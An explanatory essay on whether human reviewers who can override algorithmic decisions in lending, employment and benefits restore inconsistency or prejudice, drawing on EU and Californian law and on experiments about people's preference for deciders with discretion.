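# Human discretion in reviewing algorithmic decisions, and whether it restores bias

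## Human review of automated decisions and what discretion means

Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use software to assess people, and many have an employee review its proposals, usually with the power to change them. Lawmakers and companies present this "human in the loop" as a protection for the people being assessed. An algorithm applies one rule to every case. A reviewer who can depart from the rule can help someone it fits badly, but can also bring back the uneven or prejudiced treatment that the rule was meant to end. Experiments suggest that people like decision-makers who have this discretion.

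*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a letter that a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board in 2018 about a worker whom the company had fired from its Baltimore warehouse. The news site The Verge published the letter in 2019. According to the lawyer, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that an automatic system fired anybody and said that supervisors could override the process. By Amazon's count, about 300 full-time workers at the site, which had some 2,500, lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. That figure covers only the dismissals that went ahead, so it doesn't show how many dismissals supervisors stopped.

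The supervisor is a reviewer, a person who sees an algorithm's output on a case and can accept or change it. By Amazon's account, the reviewer was part of the process and could presumably stop a dismissal before the worker lost the job. Hennis (2026) writes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated some whose customer ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. Uber says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. A person who hears such a challenge reviews the decision on appeal, after it has taken effect.

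The cases a reviewer sees depend on when the review happens. Someone who checks every file before a decision is issued can overturn both approvals and refusals. Someone who hears appeals sees only refusals, and only those that people chose to challenge. If one group appeals less than another, perhaps because its members distrust the process or don't know they can object, the results will reflect that difference even if the reviewer is even-handed. The Social Science Research Council's overview *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found that some American bills had a human make the decision from the start, while others brought one in on appeal, under labels including "oversight", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review".

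### Score, recommendation, decision, override

Suppose somebody applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's software estimates an 18% chance that the applicant will default. This estimate is a score, a prediction with no action attached. The bank has set the software to propose refusal whenever the chance exceeds 15%, so the screen shows "refuse". This proposed action is the recommendation. A loan officer reads the file, and the bank writes to the applicant with the decision. If the officer approves the loan despite the recommendation, that decision is an override.

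Someone at the bank chose the 15% cutoff and could have chosen 20%, so an officer who approves this applicant may disagree with either the score or the cutoff. The officer may think the 18% score is too high, having learned that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Facts like this, which the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks, are called private information, and an officer who acts on them is correcting a prediction. Or the officer may accept the 18% but set aside the bank's policy because it seems too cautious, at least for this customer. The bank's records will show the same override in both cases.

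Some tools produce only a score, so reviewers have no recommendation to depart from. Anyone who wants to count overrides has to pick a cut-off and treat it as though it were the tool's recommendation, and the count will change with the cut-off.

Lawmakers do not always distinguish a system's predictions from the decisions based on them. California's new statute on automated decisions at work, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), counts predictions, scoring, recommendations and decisions as a system's "output". The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The court was considering what determined the outcome for the applicant in practice. Studying what reviewers do still requires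 the distinction, because a reviewer can accept a score and reject the action based on it.

### Three senses of discretion

Discretion here means the freedom to decide a case differently from the rule or recommendation. Lawyers and philosophers have used the word in other ways, and people arguing about reviewers often switch between meanings. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses in *The Model of Rules* (1967), using the example of a sergeant who has to pick men for a patrol.

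If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men, the order sets a standard that nobody can apply mechanically. The sergeant may have to decide, for example, whether a man with ten quiet years of service is more experienced than one with two years of fighting. The sergeant has discretion in the sense that applying the standard takes judgement.

Officials also have discretion when they have the final say. An umpire, for example, rules on whether the runner or the ball reached the base first. The question has a right answer, and the umpire may get it wrong, but the ruling stands because no higher official may overrule it.

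The lieutenant might instead tell the sergeant to take any five men, so that no standard from above binds the choice. Dworkin called this discretion in a strong sense, and called the other two senses weak. A sergeant with strong discretion who picked men out of spite would still deserve blame, but not for misreading the order.

A judge who decides on bail has discretion in the sense that the decision requires judgement, since American bail laws commonly direct the judge to consider whether the defendant will come back to court and whether release would endanger anybody. The judge has the final say only in part, because a higher court can usually review a detention order, although a short detention may end before the appeal is decided. The judge does not have discretion in the strong sense, because the law on bail is binding. In many American courts a risk-assessment tool now supplies a recommendation,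 which the judge is free to ignore, but the judge must still follow the law on bail.

A loan reviewer's position is more mixed. The bank's credit policy may tell staff to lend to people who can afford the repayments, and deciding who can takes judgement. The reviewer's decision is seldom final within the bank, because a manager or auditor can reopen the file. The reviewer has something close to strong discretion when a policy permits "exceptions" without naming the grounds for them. Anti-discrimination law still rules out some grounds, such as race, but the reviewer may otherwise choose freely, as the sergeant does when told to take any five.

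Whether a standard binds the reviewer affects what a study of overrides can find. If one does, an override can be right or wrong by that standard, and a researcher can try to check which. A reviewer with strong discretion has no such standard to be checked against, but a researcher can still ask whether the reviewer treated like cases alike or held someone's group against them. Complaints about bias are mostly about these two questions.

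How much discretion a reviewer has depends on what it is measured against. A bail judge may have complete freedom to depart from the tool but very little to depart from the law. A clerk may have written permission to override a recommendation but little freedom to do so in practice, because a manager asks for an explanation each time. When the recommendation applies a fairness rule, meaning a principle fixed in advance for treating all cases of a kind (such as the same credit cut-off for everyone, or pay by output), discretion is also freedom to depart from that principle. A reviewer who can use this freedom in an unusual case can also use it in an ordinary one.

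### Why the law puts a person there

Many reviewers have their jobs because of a legal rule. The main such rule in Europe has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented to it. In those two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

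Article 22 therefore leads organisations to use reviewers at both of the points described above. If a person takes part before the decision is made, the rule on solely automated decisions does not apply. An organisation that relies on consent or contract may automate the decision, but must then provide a human reviewer on request.

The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Having somebody just press "confirm" would therefore not be enough. The guidelines require oversight by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

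The Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over the deactivations, which Hennis ranks as the second largest GDPR fine in the EU. The regulator found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them so. Uber rejects the decision and is appealing.

*Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses hiring tools that give each candidate a "fit score". If people then make the final decision to progress or reject each candidate, the ICO counts their involvement as meaningful, and the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The ICO does not count the work of managers and psychologists who helped configure the scoring model as meaningful involvement. Having a person review only the high-scoring candidates is also not enough, because the software alone would have rejected the rest.

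In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It had heard evidence of harms including systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", a passage that Crick (2026) quotes and explains in *Human rights in the loop*. In the committee's view, reviewers need enough information and independence to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) adds that the committee wants the UK's data protection safeguards on automated decisions strengthened to match. These recommendations to the government are not yet binding.

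Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a British government department and wrote in a personal capacity, would also require that reviewers have permission to act on an independent judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. This seems right, and it is a separate requirement. An official could understand a case perfectly and form an honest view of it, but have only eleven minutes and no way to change the decision.

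The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of the tools that employers use for hiring, lenders use to judge creditworthiness and public bodies use to decide on benefits. *Article 14*, available from the European Commission in its official consolidated text, requires companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

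None of this binds companies yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. The recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and benefits, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's federation.

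Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal norm to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it is the only psychological bias named in the Act, although overseers are likely to have others. They also note that the duty falls on suppliers, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system and picks the overseers.

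Article 14 explicitly addresses the risk that a reviewer will follow the machine too readily, but not the risk that a reviewer will depart from it for bad reasons. The recitals to the 2026 amendment come closer to addressing the second risk, acknowledging that discriminatory bias could also result from the actions of organisations that use high-risk systems. The remedy is permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. This may be useful, since an employer or a bank cannot check overrides for prejudice without knowing who belongs to which group.

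California's SB 947 is narrower and more detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text that CalMatters reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other material such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee must then receive written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

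According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill applied the same ban to decisions to "deactivate" a worker, the step Uber took against its drivers. The corresponding section of the enacted law covers only discipline and termination.

All of these lawmakers and regulators want the reviewer to have real authority to change the result, not just sign off on it, but they differ over how the reviewer should use that authority. SB 947 comes closest to setting a standard. The reviewer checks whether the output is accurate, complete and not misleading, and the employer cannot use an output that fails any of these tests. The statute covers only discipline and dismissal, so the check does not apply to employees whom the system leaves alone. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but it does not specify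 grounds for doing so. Those have to come from other law and the organisation's own policies. An employer could therefore satisfy the article even if its reviewers overrode the system at whim. Critics of oversight laws have stressed that reviewers may have the power to override without using it well.

### Inconsistency, prejudice and disparity

When people worry that reviewers will "restore bias", they may have any of several things in mind.

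Inconsistency is unwanted variation in the treatment of similar cases. A strict loan officer may refuse an application that a more generous one would approve, or the same officer may approve an application on Monday that they would have refused on Friday. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the term "noise" for this variation in their 2021 book *Noise*. An applicant assigned to the stricter officer has a fair complaint even if no group is disadvantaged.

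Prejudice is treating a person worse because of their group, intentionally or not. A prejudiced reviewer can be consistent, for example by refusing every borderline applicant from one group and approving every borderline applicant from another. Making reviewers more uniform would not correct this prejudice.

Disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, and prejudice is only one of its possible causes. If one group of applicants has lower incomes on average, a lender who judges every file by income alone will approve a smaller share of its members. This practice may still be unjust, but the gap in approval rates does not show that anyone considered group membership. Showing that would require something closer to an experiment, such as sending reviewers the same file twice with only the group changed. A prejudiced reviewer can also produce no disparity if something else in the process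 offsets the effect of the prejudice.

### One override rate, three results

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. In each group, 200 are qualified, meaning they would repay. A tool recommends approval or refusal for each applicant, and a reviewer overrides 80 of its recommendations.

In case (a) the tool is exactly right and approves the 200 qualified applicants in each group. The reviewer then reverses 20 approvals and 20 refusals in each group, for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Each group still ends with 200 approvals, a rate of 40%, so the reversals create no disparity between the groups. But the decisions are now inconsistent, because in each group 20 qualified people are refused a loan that 180 others just like them receive, and 20 unqualified people get one.

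Case (b) starts with the same accurate tool, but this time the reviewer changes 40 refusals to approvals in group A and 40 approvals to refusals in group B. Group A ends with 240 approvals (48%) and group B with 160 (32%). The groups were equally qualified, so the reviewer has created a disparity of 16 percentage points. It is natural to suspect prejudice, although a reviewer who favoured long-standing customers, for example, might produce the same totals without considering the groups.

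In case (c), the tool makes the mistakes. It approves 240 people in group A, 40 of whom are unqualified. In group B it approves only 160 and rejects 40 who would have repaid. The reviewer corrects all 80 mistakes, so each group ends with its 200 qualified applicants approved.

| Case | Tool approves (A / B) | What the reviewer reverses | Final approval rates (A / B) | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review |
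|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 200 / 200 | 20 approvals and 20 refusals in each group | 40% / 40% | 0 | 80 |
| (b) | 200 / 200 | 40 refusals in A, 40 approvals in B | 48% / 32% | 0 | 80 |
| (c) | 240 / 160 | 40 approvals in A, 40 refusals in B | 40% / 40% | 80 | 0 |

The override rate is 8% every time, but it tells us little about how the reviewer changes each group's approval rate. Suppose the tool approves *T* people in a group of *n*, and the reviewer then changes *u* refusals to approvals and *d* approvals to refusals. The group's final approval rate is (*T* + *u* − *d*) / *n*, so the reviewer affects it only through the difference between *u* and *d*. The override rate adds *u* and *d* across both groups and divides by all 1,000 applicants, which loses the direction of each override and the applicant's group.

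Hennis proposes, as one test of a reviewer's authority, that the reviewer depart from the system's decision often enough to prove that review can change the outcome. This is a sensible test of authority, and a rate of zero over thousands of decisions ought to worry a regulator. But the reviewers in all three cases would pass it equally well, so the rate alone does not show that oversight is good.

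Sorting the overrides by group and direction is a clear improvement because it would distinguish the three cases, but it would not show which reviewer had done well. In both (b) and (c), 40 people in one group lose an approval and 40 in the other gain one, with the groups swapped between the two cases. Somebody who saw only those records might accuse the reviewer in (c) of prejudice against group A. The arbitrary reviewer's records in case (a) are ambiguous too. They would look the same if the tool had wrongly approved 20 people and wrongly refused 20 in each group, and the reviewer had used private information to find every one of them. Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing who was qualified. Lenders learn whether the people they approved repay, but they usually learn nothing about the people they refused.

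### Bias compared with what?

"Restores" implies a return to some earlier state, so the reviewed decisions have to be compared with a baseline. That baseline could be the algorithm alone, with nobody able to change its recommendations, or people deciding without the algorithm, as they did before the lender bought it.

In case (b), suppose that before the tool arrived the lender's officers approved 250 people in group A and 150 in group B, or 50% against 30%. The tool alone would have eliminated this 20-point gap, while the tool with a reviewer leaves a gap of 16 points. Review therefore adds 16 points of disparity compared with the tool alone, but the reviewed system has 4 points less disparity than the officers had without the tool. Both comparisons are true of the same 1,000 decisions, so a critic and a defender of the lender could each cite one in good faith.

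The right baseline depends on the decision the lender faces. A lender that already uses the tool and is deciding whether to let staff override it should compare the reviewed decisions with the algorithm alone. A lender that has no tool, and would be legally required to keep a reviewer if it bought one, should compare the reviewed decisions with those its staff make now. The algorithm alone can also be biased. In case (c), the tool produces the 16-point gap and the overrides remove it.

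## The experiment in which people chose a decider free to change the rule

Many people want a human to be able to override an algorithm's decisions. In one survey, 73% of Germans did not want algorithms to make decisions without a human check. In a European survey, 64% chose a statement that they would rather have humans make decisions about them, even though algorithms might be objective. Researchers call this reluctance to accept an algorithm's decisions, even good ones, algorithm aversion. The surveys don't show what people want from the human. They may want somebody to blame if the decision goes badly, or they may hope for an exception.

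Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, cite both surveys and describe two studies designed to distinguish wanting a human to decide from wanting a decider who can make exceptions. Students at a technical university earned money in pairs, and each could pay a small fee to choose who would divide it.

### Six ways to divide the money

At the start of a session, the computer randomly made a third of the participants "deciders" and the rest "workers". The experiment then had four stages.

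In the first stage, each decider chose one of six rules for dividing the money that a pair of workers would later earn. The computer drew one of these choices at random, so a rule that several deciders had picked had a better chance. In the second stage, the workers chose how they wanted the drawn rule applied. In the third stage, they had eight minutes to drag sliders on a screen to the exact midpoint of a scale, and earned one point, worth ten euro cents, for each slider they placed correctly. The computer then picked one worker in each pair at random, doubled that worker's earnings, and put both workers' money into a joint pot. In the fourth stage, the pot was divided.

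Because of the doubling, part of the pot came from work and part from luck, so people could disagree about how to divide it. Suppose one worker places 20 sliders and the other places 5. The table shows how many points each would receive under the six rules, with the faster worker's share first. The "bonus" is the extra money from the doubling.

| Rule | Computer doubles the 20 (pot of 45) | Computer doubles the 5 (pot of 30) |
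|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what they earned; the lucky worker keeps the bonus | 40 / 5 | 20 / 10 |
| Each keeps what they earned; they share the bonus equally | 30 / 15 | 22.5 / 7.5 |
| Each keeps what they earned; they share the bonus by output | 36 / 9 | 24 / 6 |
| The higher earner takes everything | 45 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| They share earnings and bonus equally | 22.5 / 22.5 | 15 / 15 |
| They share earnings equally and the bonus by output | 28.5 / 16.5 | 16.5 / 13.5 |

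All six are fairness rules in the sense used earlier.

### Three ways to apply the rule

One option was a free decider. The decider saw what each worker in the pair had earned and whose earnings the computer had doubled, and could then pick any of the six rules for that pair. The drawn rule stayed on the screen, but the instructions said it was "not binding". The decider received 100 points (ten euros) whatever they picked. In Dworkin's terms, this is strong discretion, though limited to the six rules.

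People could also choose a penalised decider, who had the same information and the same menu but received the 100 points for applying the drawn rule and nothing for picking any other.

The last option was the computer, which applied the drawn rule automatically.

Workers knew how the deciders and the computer had arrived at the rule, but they had not seen the rule or any of the alternatives. Jauernig and colleagues withheld these because workers might otherwise have chosen more out of self-interest than because of their attitude to algorithms. A slow worker who knew that the rule was pay by output, for instance, might have chosen a human in the hope of a switch to equal shares. The instructions also referred to the options only by number, so that words like "free" or "algorithm" would not influence the choice.

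Choosing an option cost one point. Workers could also decline to choose, pay nothing and let the computer assign them an option. Because workers who declined still had a roughly even chance of getting the option they preferred, paying made sense only if the difference between the options was worth more than about two points, or 20 cents, to them. This threshold is low, but it gave workers with a very slight preference a reason not to choose.

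### What the workers chose

In each study, the workers chose between two of the three options. Study 1, in January 2020, offered the free decider and the computer. Study 2, in February and March, offered the penalised decider and the computer.

| | Chose the human | Chose the computer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: free decider or computer (60 workers) | 33 (55%) | 11 (18%) | 16 (27%) |
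| Study 2: penalised decider or computer (58 workers) | 8 (14%) | 11 (19%) | 39 (67%) |

Eleven workers chose the computer in each study. In the study where changing the rule would cost the decider ten euros, far fewer workers wanted the human, and far more didn't care who applied the rule.

Jauernig and colleagues conclude that people value a human's freedom to depart from the rule and do not value human deciders for their own sake. Their reasoning has five steps:

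1. Workers in Study 1 preferred the free decider to the computer.
2. The free decider differs from the computer in being human and in being able to change the rule, so the preference must come from one of these features or from the two together.
3. The penalised decider is also human but has, in practice, little freedom to change the rule. Workers who value human involvement for its own sake should therefore prefer this decider to the computer.
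4. Workers in Study 2 showed no such preference.
5. So what the workers in Study 1 wanted was the freedom to change the rule.

The 33 to 11 split is unlikely to be due to chance. If workers with a preference had been equally likely to choose either option, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand tries.

The third step is less certain, because the penalty both reduces the decider's freedom and gives them a personal stake in being inflexible. A worker who generally likes dealing with people might still dislike dealing with someone who loses ten euros by being kind. If so, dislike of this particular arrangement could have masked a real liking for human involvement in Study 2. A more direct test would have asked workers to choose between the free decider and the penalised one, both human, but neither study did this.

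The fourth step relies on a null result from very few people. Only 19 workers in Study 2 expressed a preference, and 8 of them (42%) chose the human. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to about 66%, so the true share choosing the human could be a clear majority. Workers with a mild preference may also have kept their ten cents rather than express it. The study therefore rules out a strong, widespread preference for a human who follows the rule, but it could easily have missed a weak one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) give some reason to suspect that a weak preference exists, since participants in their experiments on court decisions thought a procedure was fairer with a human reviewer even when the reviewer did very little.

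The conclusion also depends on comparing two separate groups of students. The drop from 33 of 60 workers choosing the human to 8 of 58 is much too large to be explained by sampling error. But nobody assigned students at random to one study or the other, so some difference between the groups might have contributed. This is a minor concern, because the procedures were similar and the studies ran only weeks apart. A bigger concern is that the students came from a technical university. Jauernig and colleagues suspect that such people are unusually comfortable with algorithms, and that a more technophobic sample might prefer a human even without discretion.

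On balance, the evidence that freedom mattered to these workers is good. The evidence that human involvement did not matter is much weaker.

It is also not certain why the freedom mattered. The default rule was drawn at random from strangers' proposals, and the workers had never seen it, so they might reasonably have wanted a decider who could replace it if it was bad. That would show distrust of the rule rather than a liking for exceptions, and it might fade if people knew the rule and accepted it. Jauernig and colleagues acknowledge that workers might have felt differently about a rule adopted by majority vote.

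### The missing option: an algorithm with discretion

The experiment included a human decider free to change the rule, a human bound by it, and a computer bound by it. No worker could choose a computer that was free to change the rule, so the results do not show whether the workers valued discretion in general or only human discretion. If people like discretion in general, a lender could satisfy its applicants with software that makes exceptions; otherwise, it needs a human reviewer.

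Jauernig and colleagues allow in a footnote that a deep-learning system might imitate human mercy, but argue that its mercy would have to be random, because anything systematic could have gone into the rule beforehand. They doubt that people have random mercy in mind. This argument seems to count equally against human mercy, which either follows a pattern that somebody could in principle have written into the rule or is no less random than the machine's. People may value judgement about circumstances that the author of the rule did not foresee, and a system that has learned from many examples might be able to exercise that too.

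Such a system is now practical to build. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and a range of language models from 2024 and 2025 a set of situations in which following a policy strictly might be unreasonable. In one, a family applying for welfare benefits earned one dollar more than the limit, and 79% of the people approved the benefits anyway. In another, a friend who needed flour for a birthday cake had set a limit of $10, the flour cost $10.01, and 92% of the people bought it. The models usually refused to make exceptions, often even when the violation was very small. Instructing them to reason from an ethical theory, such as consequentialism, made little difference, but further training on people's decisions together with their explanations worked. Some models needed only 50 such examples to start making more human-like exceptions,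 including in situations unrelated to those in their training.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found a similar rigidity when they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern, and changing the prompt did not make the model behave more like them. So the models in both studies resembled the rule-bound computer of the 2020 experiment by default, but training can evidently make them less rigid. A researcher could now train a model on the choices of one group of deciders and offer workers a choice between that model and a human free to change the rule.

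Some evidence suggests that workers would turn down an algorithm with discretion. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, a 2026 paper, includes a study in which 302 people considered AI either for enforcing moral rules or for making moral decisions. Preference for AI averaged 46.9 for enforcement and 34.5 for decisions. People who considered enforcement were also more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). If the same attitude applies to dividing money, giving an algorithm discretion could make it less welcome, and the workers in 2020 specifically wanted a human's discretion. But the people in the later study answered as observers, so their answers are only weak evidence of what workers would choose with their own pay at stake.

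### What the deciders did with their freedom

Most deciders kept the rule. Four of the 20 free deciders in Study 1 replaced it, as did one of the 15 penalised deciders in Study 2, at a cost of ten euros. Each of the five went back to the rule they had proposed in the first stage, before any worker had started the slider task. Their proposals were not all the same, so this was not a general move towards one rule, such as equal shares.

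All five of these deciders switched to the rule they had originally proposed. Had each of them picked at random from the five rules other than the drawn one, the chance of this would have been 1 in 3,125. If they had been responding to the pair in front of them, at least one would probably have chosen a rule other than their own proposal. A decider who had proposed pay by output, for example, might have switched to equal shares out of pity for a worker who had placed only five sliders and then missed out on the doubling. The five seem to have had a principle from the start, lost the draw, and used their freedom to impose the principle anyway. More deciders may have felt the same way, as Jauernig and colleagues point out, because anyone whose own proposal won the draw had no need to switch.

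More charitably, some of the five may have studied the figures and concluded that their original rule suited this pair well. Five people are too few to settle this, and the deciders had little to respond to. They learned what each worker had earned and who had been lucky, but the computer also had this information, and the rules were already designed to handle it. The deciders had no private information, such as that a worker had hurt a hand that morning. A reviewer who learns such things might use discretion differently.

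As a result, workers were treated inconsistently, because their points depended on which decider they got. Suppose that in each of two pairs, one worker completed 20 sliders and by luck had that score doubled, the other completed 5, and the drawn rule was equal shares. If the first pair's decider kept the rule, each worker would get 22.5 points. If the second pair's decider believed that people should keep whatever they earn, including by luck, and changed the rule, the workers would get 40 and 5.

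The workers who paid for a free decider probably got nothing for their money. The computer drew the default rule at random from the deciders' proposals and matched deciders to pairs at random, so a decider who went back to their own proposal gave the pair another random pick from the same set. In advance, a worker facing such a decider had about the same chance of getting each rule as a worker facing the computer. A free decider could improve a worker's prospects only by adapting the rule to the case, and there is no sign that deciders did this.

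### Lower output under the free decider

Workers under the free decider also placed fewer sliders, averaging 19.2 against 28.0 for workers under the computer, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Jauernig and colleagues suggest that low performers expected the free decider to take pity on them. They add that borrowers who count on a lenient loan officer might likewise become less careful with money. They also accept that lower ability could explain the gap as well as lower motivation.

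Of the 40 people who worked under the free decider, 33 had asked for that decider before the task began, perhaps with some idea of how well they would do. If people who expect to be slow prefer a decider who might be lenient, output under that decider will be lower even if nobody reduces their effort.

The 16 workers who chose neither option make a fairer comparison, because the computer assigned them largely at random. The published averages imply that the seven who ended up under the free decider placed about 17 sliders each, and the nine under the computer about 30. Self-selection cannot explain that gap, so it is weak evidence that the prospect of a free decider reduced effort. With groups this small, one or two unusually fast or slow people could shift the average a long way. In Study 2, where the human had a strong incentive to follow the rule, workers under the human placed slightly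 more sliders than those under the computer (26.0 against 22.6), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Anonymous workers

The workers sat in closed cubicles and the deciders never learned who they were, so a decider could not favour men over women or Germans over foreigners. Jauernig and colleagues wanted to rule out hidden discrimination so that fear of it could not explain an aversion to the algorithm. This makes the preference for a free decider easier to interpret, but it also means the experiment could not have detected prejudice in how deciders used their freedom.

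The free decider in this experiment was also a safer choice than a human reviewer often is. At worst, a worker faced a stranger whose idea of fair pay they disliked. A loan applicant who asks for a human may also worry about what the loan officer thinks of their name or accent. The 55% who chose the free decider did not face that risk, and people with more to fear from a human's judgement may choose differently. In an experiment on punishment, Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, found that people who had broken a rule badly preferred to be punished by an algorithm when they did not know how severe the penalty would be.

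## Whether a preference for discretion is a reason to give reviewers discretion

A company that wanted its reviewers to override algorithms freely could cite the workers who paid for a free decider in 2020. Its argument would need three claims:

1. People prefer deciders who have discretion.
2. They have the same preference about people who review automated systems in everyday use.
3. If people prefer a certain kind of decider, that is a reason to design review accordingly.

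Even if all three hold, they give the company only one reason among others, and each is open to doubt.

### An experiment in which most people chose the algorithm

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) also had students in Germany earn money and choose who would divide it, but most of these students chose the algorithm. The 192 participants earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros against the clock) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The experimenters then paired them, showed each person both sets of earnings, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. Everyone chose six times, with a new partner each time.

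The human was an uninvolved participant who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". Participants learned that the algorithm relied on a survey of several hundred people who had judged what a fair division would be in the same tasks.

People chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected fear of favouritism to matter, so in some sessions they revealed which of two paintings each person, including the human decider, preferred. Shared taste is a standard way to create mild group loyalty in a laboratory. Revealing these preferences made almost no difference to the choices, even for people whose taste matched the decider's.

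The human in this experiment had strong discretion, with no rule to follow beyond being fair, but most participants still turned the human down. People therefore do not always prefer a decider with discretion.

The same participants rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher than a comparable one by the algorithm, on seven-point scales for satisfaction and fairness, although the fairness difference was statistically borderline. They reacted much more strongly to decisions that followed no single principle, such as one that shared out the tokens from effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything. They rated these about 1.4 points lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. But they did not rate a decision measurably lower for following a principle they didn't share. In an earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) quote a participant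 who had gained from a mixed decision and still thought it unfair to the other player.

The algorithm mixed principles in 13% of its decisions and the humans in only 3%, because the algorithm decided by lottery and drew separately for each kind of token. For example, when one player had 100 tokens from effort and the other had none, 76% of the people surveyed had left the tokens alone and 22% had split them equally. The algorithm used those percentages as its probabilities, so two identical pairs could get different results.

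This algorithm had no fixed rule, so it comes closer than the 2020 computer to a machine that may depart from a rule. But the participants did not know about the lottery, so their choices are poor evidence that people would accept a machine with discretion. Their ratings suggest they would dislike a machine that departed from principle at random.

People can prefer one decider to another because they guess wrongly what each will do. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human, perhaps because they expected a person to respect what they had earned. But the human deciders tended to divide tokens more equally than the algorithm did, so these participants were probably choosing the decider more likely to give some of their tokens away.

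### Surveys about more serious decisions

Larger studies have found the opposite preference. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, put ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. A strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about one of four kinds of decision. Each person rated how acceptable it would be for a human to decide and for an automated system to decide. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

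| Decision | Human | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

Participants rated the human significantly higher in every scenario except insurance. The gap was widest for jobs and mortgages. In the prison scenario, fewer than half found even the human acceptable.

These results are hard to compare with the token experiment because the studies differ in several ways, including what people knew about the algorithm. Kaiser and colleagues found that a brief account of the algorithm's data cut the majority for humans by eleven percentage points, whereas a brief account of the human's expertise raised it by only three. Chugunova and Luhan's participants had all read an account of the algorithm's data, which was flattering because the data came from a survey about their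 exact situation. This probably explains part of the difference in results, but it can't explain all of it, because most people in the six countries still preferred a human after reading about the data.

The human's job also differed between the tasks. In the token experiment, the person dividing the tokens had no information that the algorithm lacked, because both used the earnings shown on the screen. Discretion meant only a choice between principles of fairness, and for that purpose the pooled views of several hundred people may well look safer than the views of one stranger. Many of the people whom Bosri and colleagues surveyed hoped that a human would notice what the data missed. They mentioned job applicants' interpersonal skills, and the young adults, immigrants and gig workers who have had no time to build a long credit history.

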